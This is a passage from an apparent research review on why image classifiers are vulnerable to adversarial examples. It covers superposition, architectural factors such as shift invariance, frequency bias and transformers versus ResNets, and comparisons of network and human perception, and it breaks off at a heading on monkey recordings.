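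Elhage and colleagues then attacked larger versions with changes of up to 10% of the average input length. These networks reproduce their input instead of choosing a label, so vulnerability here means how much the attack raises the error relative to a network without superposition. Gradient attacks often failed because of gradient masking, since the output units were inactive 99% of the time in very sparse data. Elhage and colleagues therefore calculated the best attack on each feature directly from $W$. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

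Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training on attacks of 80% of the input's length. The researchers hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks, each with 20 hidden units, on data with 100 equally important features, of which between 10% and 100% were present at a time. The rarer the features, the more of them each network stored and the more vulnerable it became. With the directly calculated attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. A gradient attack showed the same trend, except that vulnerability dipped markedly where the features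 settled into opposite pairs.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, so these networks differ in more than superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should reduce the effect they report, because sparser inputs leave fewer output units active for an attacker to use. Adversarial training is a further check, since it changes the network but not the distribution of the original inputs. At a given sparsity, it lowered both the number of features per dimension and the vulnerability. Many of the resulting networks were more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

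Their measure of features per dimension is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of units. It falls when a network drops features or when all the feature vectors get shorter. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same set-up and counted the features whose vectors had shrunk almost to zero. Adversarial training made the network drop more features at all four sparsity levels tested, although Elimadi chose those levels because the difference was consistent there.

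Elimadi also built data with 30 strong features, scaled by 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2, to imitate robust and non-robust features. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features. This was almost guaranteed, because the attack budget was 10% of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could therefore erase or imitate any weak feature with a fraction of the budget.

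### Predicting attacks and transfer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a toy classifier in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Unlike a toy network that reproduces its input, a classifier has labels to get wrong. Its inputs come in groups, one per class, and the correct label is the group with the largest sum. The network compresses the inputs into $m$ units, then computes a score for each of $k$ classes. The correct label is still known after the input is changed, so an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

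Let $W_e$ be the weights from the inputs to the $m$ units, and let $w_c$ be the direction along which the network reads class $c$. The change of fixed L2 length that most raises the score of class $t$ relative to class $s$ is

$$
\delta \propto W_e^{\top} (w_t - w_s) .
$$

The attack therefore changes inputs that belong to neither class if their directions overlap with $w_t - w_s$. Changes found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with 0 for random changes. Because the network is linear, the formula is the gradient of the score difference, which the attack would follow with or without superposition. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that superposition is the cause.

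The robust accuracy of these networks is more informative. The table gives it for a budget of 0.2.

| Units | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes increases along each row, which could make the task harder even without superposition. Comparing rows helps separate the two effects and shows that crowding causes most of the drop in this task. Five classes in five units give 92.0%, while six classes in two units give 31.0%. Ten classes in five units give 87.2%, while eight in two units give only 11.1%.

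Stevinson and colleagues also used the toy classifier to explain why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's arrangement of features is a rotated copy of another's, the features overlap in the same way and the best attacks are the same. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs of certain pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% transferred. With a stronger pattern of correlations across all the classes, every network learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Superposition could produce both the adversarial examples that networks share and those specific to one network.

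An independent replication reproduced the trends in all these toy results. Some of its robust accuracies differed from the originals by up to 19 points, partly because of longer training and a stronger attack.

### A narrow layer in an image classifier

The same researchers then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. The ten class directions have to overlap heavily if this layer has two units, but can all be at right angles if it has ten. The researchers used these overlaps to predict how strongly each attack would push the image towards or away from each of the eight classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that changed the predicted class from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The last column gives the correlation between the predicted and actual pushes.

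| Units in the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the correlation also fell, from 0.80 with two units to 0.33 with ten. So the overlaps predict the side effects of an attack when the layer is narrow.

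Robust accuracy was about equally low at every width, so the overlap between class directions doesn't predict whether the attack succeeds. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability doesn't come from a general loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images did rise with width. But the result also counts against overlapping class directions as the main cause, because the network with ten units had little such overlap and still got 86% of the attacked images wrong. Features in earlier layers may also overlap, and the experiment did not control that overlap. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

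### The indirect test on ResNet-18

Nobody has a list of the features in earlier layers, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on a standard ImageNet ResNet-18 and on versions adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Each autoencoder could use only 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. At each limit, the autoencoders reproduced the activations of the more robust networks with less error.

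They interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition. An autoencoder has more to represent when a layer of fixed size holds more features, and strongly overlapping features are harder to tell apart. They say they know of no other change in the network that would lower the error.

An autoencoder's reconstruction error depends strongly on how many features are active together, which is not the same as how much they overlap. A layer of 512 units, each with its own independent feature that is always active, has no superposition, but an autoencoder limited to 32 features at a time would reproduce it badly. The pentagon's features overlap heavily, yet they are easy to reproduce when only one is present at a time. Another possible explanation for the lower error is therefore that adversarial training makes the network ignore fine detail, so that its activations become simpler. Gorton and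 Lewis standardised the activations first, but this does not remove differences in how the units vary together.

They also counted active features. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 on ordinary images to 351 under projected gradient descent, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. A one-step attack raised it only to 128. They did not compare these counts with counts under random changes of the same size, which would show how much the count rises for any unfamiliar image. The paper also calls the network ResNet-18 but lists layer widths of 256 to 2,048, which belong to ResNet-50, so one of these details must be wrong.

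The problem isn't limited to this test. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points. They scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

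### Measurements that point the other way

If superposition causes the vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction with a different measure. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and compute the share $p_i$ of the total activation that belongs to each feature $i$. The number of effective features is

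$$
F = \exp\Big( -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \Big) .
$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation give $F = 4$. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, $F$ is only 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of units gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means features have to share units. In toy models with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

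Adversarial training raised the number of effective features, $F$, in some cases and lowered it in others. On two-class tasks, $F$ rose to as much as double its original value, while on ten-class tasks it fell by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the deepest layers had up to four times as many as before. The increase in the deep layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

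Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network becomes robust by adding features if it has spare capacity and by dropping some if it doesn't. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, because a ResNet-18 needs far more of its capacity for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. But the two groups also measured different things, and running both measures on the same networks would be a better test of this explanation.

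The increase is also weaker evidence against the superposition hypothesis than it first appears. A layer with 512 channels could go from 50 effective features to 200 without any having to overlap. The paper reports the changes in ResNet-18 relative to the standard network, so we can't tell whether the deep layers gained enough features that some must share units. Even the smallest training budget it lists, 0.1 (about 25/255), is about three times the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10.

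The count also depends on the autoencoder. With a weak sparsity penalty, $F$ kept growing as Bereska and colleagues enlarged the autoencoder, because the larger autoencoders split single features into several. They therefore recommend comparing only networks measured with the same settings. Even then, the comparison is fair only if the autoencoder works equally well on standard and robust networks, which is hard to check without knowing the true features.

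### The missing experiment

The decisive test would be to lower superposition in an ordinary image classifier, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether robustness improves. In the toy models, researchers lower superposition by making the features more common in the data. But they cannot choose how often fur or wheels appear in photographs, and they have no complete list of the other features they would need to make more common.

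Widening the layers instead would confound the comparison, because it increases the network's capacity and the network may use that capacity for more features. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, doubling the number of units doubled the number of features stored, so the crowding stayed the same. Adversarial training changes the measurements, but it also changes much else in the network, so a robust network with less superposition may be robust for another reason.

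Another approach is to penalise the overlaps directly. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, did this in a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. They trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on the overlap between its directions, inserted it halfway through the model, and fine-tuned the model around it. The overlaps shrank, and accuracy on school mathematics problems did not change significantly. Replacing one feature with another also disturbed the rest of the model's reasoning less. The penalty acts on the features the autoencoder finds, which may not be the model's own, and the researchers leave open whether the model became harder to attack. Applying the same procedure to a convolutional network, and then testing the whole network with a strong attack, would come closer to testing the superposition hypothesis than any of the experiments on robust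 ResNets.

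## Experiments that change the architecture

Most of the networks described so far are convolutional, so part of their vulnerability might come from convolution itself. Researchers have enlarged the filters, given each position its own weights, or replaced convolution altogether, and measured how easily an attacker can fool the modified network.

### Shift invariance and the margin

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that a network can become easier to fool by learning to ignore shifts. Their simplest example has two classes with one training image each, a white dot on grey and a black dot on grey. Each image has $d$ pixels, with grey represented by 0, white by 1 and black by −1.

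A linear classifier that can use position puts all its weight on the dot's pixel. An attacker has to turn the dot grey to reach the boundary. That change has an L2 length of 1 and leaves a blank image that belongs to neither class.

Now suppose the classifier must give the same label wherever the dot is. Its best option is to weight all pixels equally, because with unequal weights some positions of the dot score worse than others. It then uses only the sum of the pixel values, which is 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black one. An attacker can bring the sum from 1 to 0 by darkening every pixel by $1/d$, and the length of this change is

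$$
\sqrt{d \cdot \frac{1}{d^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} .
$$

This is 0.036 for an image 28 pixels on a side and 0.0045 for one 224 pixels on a side, and the white dot is still plainly visible.

Singla and colleagues proved that very wide two-layer networks learn these two rules. A fully connected network uses the dot's pixel, and a convolutional network that averages over all positions uses the sum. Ordinary trained networks came close to the predicted distances.

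The fragility in this example comes from combining shift invariance with averaging, not from shift invariance alone. A classifier could instead add the values of the brightest and darkest pixels, which also gives 1 for a white dot anywhere and −1 for a black dot anywhere. To fool it, an attacker would have to dim the white dot to 0.5 and darken another pixel to −0.5, a change of length 0.71 whatever the size of the image. A convolutional network can compute this rule with max pooling over the whole image.

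The cleanest test on real images used MNIST and networks with one layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the image. Without padding around the image, each filter fits in only one position and the network is fully connected. With more padding, the filters slide further and the network becomes more shift-invariant. The share of digits that kept their predicted label after a random shift rose from 18% without padding to 98% with the most padding. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to adversarial examples. However, more padding also means averaging over more positions, so the test does not separate the effect of shift invariance from the effect of averaging.

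The comparisons between larger networks are harder to interpret. On ImageNet, AlexNet was both the least shift-invariant of the convolutional networks tested and the most robust, but it also differs from the others in depth, filter size and accuracy. The attack was also fairly weak, with ten steps from a single starting point.

An experiment with artificial data shows when shift invariance makes a network easier to fool. Each class contained 50 patterns of 2,000 values. When the patterns were random, an attacker needed an average change of 0.113 to fool a fully connected network but only 0.033 to fool a convolutional one. When the patterns were regular waves, the fully connected network was easier to fool, requiring a change of 0.129 compared with 0.272 for the convolutional one. Shifting a random pattern adds new directions that the classifier has to treat alike, and Singla and colleagues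 suggest that this brings the classes closer together. Shifting a wave adds no new directions, because a shifted wave is a combination of two waves already in the class.

### Fine detail and local filters

Many researchers have described adversarial perturbations in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and form its broad shading, while high-frequency waves change within a few pixels and form fine detail.

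Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 test images into high-frequency and low-frequency parts. For some images, a ResNet-18 correctly labeled the high-frequency part, in which people see almost nothing, but mislabeled the low-frequency part, which looks nearly the same as the original. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested ImageNet networks on images containing only high frequencies. These networks reached about 50% accuracy using patterns that are nearly invisible. Fine detail therefore predicts the label, which fits the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that photographs contain useful non-robust features.

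Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) propose in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that small filters make networks favour fine detail. The reason is that a narrow filter cannot respond to slow waves and ignore all fast ones. For example, a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ passes 99% of a wave that repeats every 32 pixels. It cancels a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, but still passes half of a wave that repeats every four pixels. An even average over 16 pixels cancels both fast patterns and passes 64% of the slow one.

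Ortega Caro and colleagues tested whether networks with small filters pick up fine detail more readily. They added a faint signal that revealed the class to CIFAR-10 images, in the low, medium or high frequencies, and trained linear networks of several designs. Without the signal, linear networks like these reach roughly 35% to 41% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of the deeper versions.

| Network | Signal in low frequencies | Medium | High |
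| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small filters, same weights everywhere | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small filters, separate weights at each position | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Filters as wide as the image | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | 100.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

Only the ordinary convolutional design found the signal reliably at medium and high frequencies, so the bias requires both small filters and shared weights. Adversarial perturbations for networks with small shared filters also contained more high frequencies than those for the other designs, and perturbations for a ResNet-18 contained more than those for vision transformers of similar accuracy.

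This evidence is good for the kind of perturbation that works best on CIFAR-10. The accompanying theorem is weaker support because it covers only linear networks.

### Frequencies and the dataset

Blurring or compressing an image removes fine detail, but adversarial perturbations can also be coarse. Several proposed defences relied on JPEG compression and failed for this reason. Yin and colleagues showed this by adding one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images. Their standard network made many errors at every frequency except the very lowest, so an attacker who cannot use fine detail can use coarser patterns. The perturbations that projected gradient descent found for this network were spread evenly over all frequencies. They look like fine noise only by comparison with photographs, in which low frequencies dominate.

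Adversarial training moved the perturbations towards low frequencies. It also raised accuracy on blurred CIFAR-10 images from 73% to 82%, but lowered accuracy on images with artificial fog, a low-frequency disturbance, from 90% to 73%.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found that much of what earlier work had reported was specific to CIFAR-10. The perturbation frequencies that most affected a standard ResNet-18 were high on CIFAR-10, but low to middle on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of it. The results were similar for VGG-16 and for L2 attacks. Shrinking the ImageNet pictures did not reproduce the CIFAR-10 result, so image size does not explain the difference.

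Networks also rely on low frequencies more for some datasets than for others. Maiya and colleagues randomly removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, then tested on normal images. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet.

This is consistent with the results of Ortega Caro and colleagues, who compared designs on the same data, whereas Maiya and colleagues compared datasets using the same design. Ortega Caro and colleagues also found no difference between designs on MNIST, which has little useful fine detail. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise concludes that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on both the dataset and the network. Small shared filters make fine detail easier to learn, and a network relies on that detail if it helps predict the label.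 But high frequencies cannot explain the vulnerability of convolutional networks in general, since the most effective perturbations on ImageNet are at other frequencies.

### Changing single components

If sensitivity to fine detail were the main problem, making the first layer ignore that detail should help a lot. Wang and colleagues tried this without retraining, by replacing each value in a first-layer filter with the sum of itself and its eight neighbours. This turns a checkerboard filter of 1s and −1s, which responds to the finest patterns, into a plain average with nine equal values. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack is projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.03, about 8/255.

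| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 85.6% | 0.3% |
| Standard, smoothed filters | 63.1% | 8.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed filters | 63.8% | 33.7% |

Smoothing the filters lowered the standard network's clean accuracy by 22.5 points and raised its accuracy under attack by 8.3. It lowered both accuracies in the adversarially trained network, even though that network's filters were already smoother than the standard network's. Smooth filters therefore seem to be mostly a by-product of robustness.

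Batch normalisation may make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, as Galloway and colleagues reported. Wang and colleagues link that result to their own later finding that batch normalisation made a network pick up more high-frequency information, probably because rescaling the activations strengthens faint signals. Networks can also be vulnerable without it. Singla and colleagues found that VGG networks without batch normalisation were much less robust than AlexNet.

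A new activation function, k-winners-take-all, made networks look more robust mainly by hiding the gradient.

*The Role of Feature Vector Scale in the Adversarial Vulnerability* (2025) examines the length (norm) of the feature vector, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes its scores. If an attack moves this vector sideways by 1, a vector of length 2 turns by 27°, but one of length 10 turns by only 6°. A VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 was much easier to fool on images with short vectors. However, the length also reflects how confident the network is, as the paper acknowledges, so the result may mean little more than that images near a decision boundary are easier to push across it. The experiment also did not test whether lengthening the vectors makes a network more robust.

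### Transformers and convolutional networks

Replacing convolution with attention is a much larger change. Singla and colleagues attacked two vision transformers and two ResNets, all trained on the same large version of ImageNet, and found the transformers much more robust. The transformers were also somewhat less shift-invariant, keeping their label under a shift 78% and 84% of the time, compared with 87% and 88% for the ResNets. This is only a hint that shift invariance explains the gap in robustness, because the comparison covers just four networks and they differ in many other ways.

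None of those four had adversarial training, which has far more effect than any of the changes above. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs under adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with synthetic images added. The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
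| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Transformer, base size | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Transformer, large | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Transformer, base size | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Transformer, large | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title comes mainly from the last row, where the transformer had five times as many passes through the data as the WideResNet. With equal passes, the base-size transformer leads by 0.62 points with a third as many weights. That lead depends on a setting that balances clean against robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues tried five values of this setting and compared the results on the test images. The lead shrinks to 0.29 points with the value that works best for WideResNets, and disappears with the highest value they tried.

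They also tested whether the transformer's advantage came from its training algorithm. Switching a smaller WideResNet to that algorithm raised its robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%. The transformer needed the algorithm because its clean accuracy was just 75% with the one normally used for WideResNets.

Model size and synthetic data had much larger effects. The larger WideResNet's robust accuracy is more than 3 points higher than the smaller one's. The base-size transformer kept 73.8% accuracy under a 40-step attack when nine tenths of its training images were synthetic, but only 56.9% when none were. Given enough data, then, the choice between convolution and attention makes little difference to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 74.97% exceeds the 73.71% of the best WideResNet on RobustBench, but the two networks differ in size, data and length of training.

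### A claim of robustness without adversarial training

In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network trained without adversarial examples. If correct, this would be higher than any figure in the table above, with less than a three-hundredth of the computation used to train the best WideResNet.

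The network represents each position in the image by a set of arrows of fixed length. In each of several steps, every arrow turns partly towards a direction set by the image and partly towards one set by its neighbours. If a perturbation disturbs a few arrows, the others are meant to turn them back. Before learning the labels, the network also learns to predict its representation of one altered version of a photograph from another version of the same photograph, a method the researchers call predictive learning.

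| Network | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 with predictive learning | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| Rotating arrows | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| Rotating arrows with predictive learning | 86.81% | 76.63% |

The arrows start in random directions, so Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for networks with random components. This version runs two gradient attacks instead of the usual four attacks, and they averaged each gradient over 20 random draws. They separately ran the Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and it left 81.81% of the images correctly classified. This attack did worse than the gradient attacks, which is reassuring.

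A transfer attack using adversarial examples made for an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced the accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the headline figure. An attacker with full access to a network should do better than one who has never seen it, so the direct attacks missed many adversarial examples. This is a typical symptom of gradient masking. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.59%, and probably lower, because the direct attacks may succeed on some of the images on which the transfer attack failed. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might also lower the figure.

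The result also depends on the number of dimensions the arrows have. With four instead of two, clean accuracy rises to 92.06% but robust accuracy falls to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that arrows in a plane constrain one another too tightly for an attacker to move them separately. Alternatively, the two-dimensional version may only make the gradient harder to follow, as many earlier defences did.

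The arrows can also start in fixed directions, which allows a better test. Habibi and colleagues report 76.81% for such a network, but they used the same two-attack protocol. Both the full AutoAttack and an attack designed for the rotating arrows would be valid tests of this network. If a substantial part of its robustness survived both, that would also be important evidence about convolution, because each arrow's neighbours influence it through ordinary convolutional filters.

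### How much is specific to convolution

Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, using 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The set included fully connected networks, networks with separate weights at each position, vision transformers, and transformers with no shared weights in the first layer. The attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every network, including those without convolution, so the vulnerability of standard networks at this budget does not depend on convolution.

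Differences between designs can still appear at smaller budgets, where the attack does not fool every network on nearly every image. The MNIST experiment with padding is the best evidence that convolution matters there, but the size of the effect on large photographs is uncertain. Convolution also affects which perturbations work best, at least on CIFAR-10. With equal passes of adversarial training, the transformers lead the WideResNet by at most 1.5 points, while adversarial training raises a convolutional network's robust accuracy from zero to about 70%.

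The main cause must therefore be something all these networks share. They all learned from labelled photographs by gradient descent, with a loss that rewards only correct labels on those photographs. Changing the architecture changes none of this, so these experiments cannot separate the effects of the images and the training method.

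## Comparisons with human and monkey vision

Unlike these networks, people and monkeys do not learn to recognise objects mainly from labelled photographs. Comparing them with networks can therefore help show whether recognition can be both accurate and robust in practice, and whether adversarial perturbations contain anything that a different visual system can use.

The comparison is uneven because an attacker can compute a network's gradient but not a brain's. Every perturbation in the experiments below came from a network, so each attack on a person or a monkey was in effect a transfer attack.

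### Guessing a network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess how a network had labelled strange images. The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet had given labels such as "bagel" and "pinwheel". People chose between AlexNet's label for a pattern and its label for another pattern, and picked the right one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Further experiments used images resembling television static, altered digits, photographs with noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects. Most participants again chose the network's label more often than chance.

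In one version, people chose among all 48 labels, and Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of them agreed with AlexNet at above-chance rates. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this figure is the share of people who beat chance and doesn't show how often they agreed with the network. Someone guessing on 48 images with 48 labels gets one match on average, so a participant needed only two matches to count as agreeing. By the same scoring, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing. The participants matched AlexNet on 10% of the images on average, compared with 2% for guessing.

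Dujmović and colleagues then chose harder alternatives. For a pattern with a bright orange curve that AlexNet labelled "volcano", they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the other options. Across ten such patterns, agreement was 28.5%, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, people had apparently ruled out labels by colour and rough shape. When Dujmović and colleagues made new images by following a network's gradient from random noise, agreement was no better than chance.

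Most of these images are not slightly altered photographs, so they reveal little about adversarial examples in the strict sense. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They suggest that such changes may be too fine for the eye to resolve. If so, people's immunity to them would be weak evidence about how the brain recognises objects.

### Brief glimpses and forced choices

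Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed perturbations that were more likely to fool people. They attacked ten convolutional networks at once, because changes that fool many networks transfer better. They also added a layer that blurs the image as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The L∞ limit on the perturbations was 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and large enough to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by bursts of noise, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

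People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on the originals. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but broke its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations caused fewer mistakes. In another test, with a budget of 40/255, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an airplane that an attack had pushed towards "dog". They chose the class the attack had targeted more than half the time, so the perturbations influenced which answer people gave as well as making the pictures harder to see.

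The effect on people was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. It appears to report the same data as Elsayed and colleagues, with identical numbers of people in each group, so it is not an independent replication. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that Elsayed and colleagues had not used to make them. Some of the effect on people may come from perturbations that hide important details. In a version with no time limit, people still misclassified 13.5% of the perturbed cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

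Veerabadran and colleagues' other experiments used smaller perturbations and longer viewing times. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked. For example, one version of a photograph of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks people were asked to choose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Their preference changed with the question, so general distortion can't explain it.

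With a perturbation budget of only 2/255, people's choices matched the attack's prediction 52% of the time. The effect was tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with the budget. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose the predicted version 85.3% of the time.

People made few errors when they only had to name what a picture showed, even at 16/255, so the 52% is not an error rate. The result shows that the perturbations contain a faint pattern that people can use when nothing else distinguishes the options. This fits the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that such patterns predict the labels of new photographs. But people may be responding to the traces of robust features that Goh found in similar perturbations, so the experiment does not show that human vision uses non-robust features.

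### Perturbations made with robust networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) obtained much larger effects by attacking robust networks instead of standard ones. They perturbed photographs of animals using several versions of ResNet-50, then showed each picture for 200 milliseconds to people who chose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab. At an L2 budget of 30, perturbations made with a network trained at a budget of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. When they targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size from a standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect.

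Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the result does not depend on a brief glimpse. The changes generated with the robust network were much more efficient than blending in a photograph of the target category, which did not work within the same perturbation budget.

Whether these changes are small is debatable. Gaziv and colleagues note that two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 in L2 distance, and that random noise with an L2 length of 30 does not stop people from recognising objects. But a change of that length, spread evenly, alters every pixel value by about 20/255, five times the usual L∞ budget for ImageNet. A year earlier, two of the same researchers had noted in another paper that it is trivial to fool people with an L2 budget above 20, because an attacker can paste in a small picture of the target object. If the changes turn a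 photograph of a frog into a picture of a dog, people who answer "dog" are not making a mistake.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that robust networks respond to some of the same patterns as people. The recognisable features of robust networks and the invalid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study also suggest this. The experiment is weaker evidence that people share the vulnerability of standard networks.

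Robust networks may draw the boundaries between classes in different places than people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks disagreed. One might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks in the study matched individual people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made with it. The majority answer of other people matched them at least 85% of the time.

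The average had to be near 50%, because the two networks always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them matched each person's choice. It is more informative that none of the four networks did clearly better than the others, even though people largely agreed with each other. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary photographs, because the pictures came from a search for cases where robust networks disagree.

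### Model metamers

Networks can also produce nearly the same activations for two images that look completely different to a person. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) calls such images model metamers, after the term for physically different colours that look identical.

Researchers made model metamers by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the activations in a chosen layer of a network closely matched those for a photograph. Every later layer then received almost the same input, so the network gave both images the same label. People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised most of those made from early layers, but their accuracy fell to near chance for the last layers of standard networks. Many of the images from those last layers looked like noise.

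Networks trained without labels gave similar results, and training on stylised images did not help, so neither labels nor texture bias explains the mismatch. Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, though those from late layers were still harder to recognise than ordinary photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a search without gradients to find images that a network treats as equivalent. Similarly, people were better at classifying the images found for a robust ResNet-50 than those found for a standard one.

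However, more robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One smoothed its feature maps before shrinking them, and the other began with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. People recognised the smoothed network's metamers much more easily. A network can therefore become harder to fool without becoming more like people in what it ignores.

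Metamers that people could not recognise were usually unrecognisable to other networks too. Much of the mismatch is therefore specific to each network rather than a general difference between networks and brains.

### Recordings from monkeys

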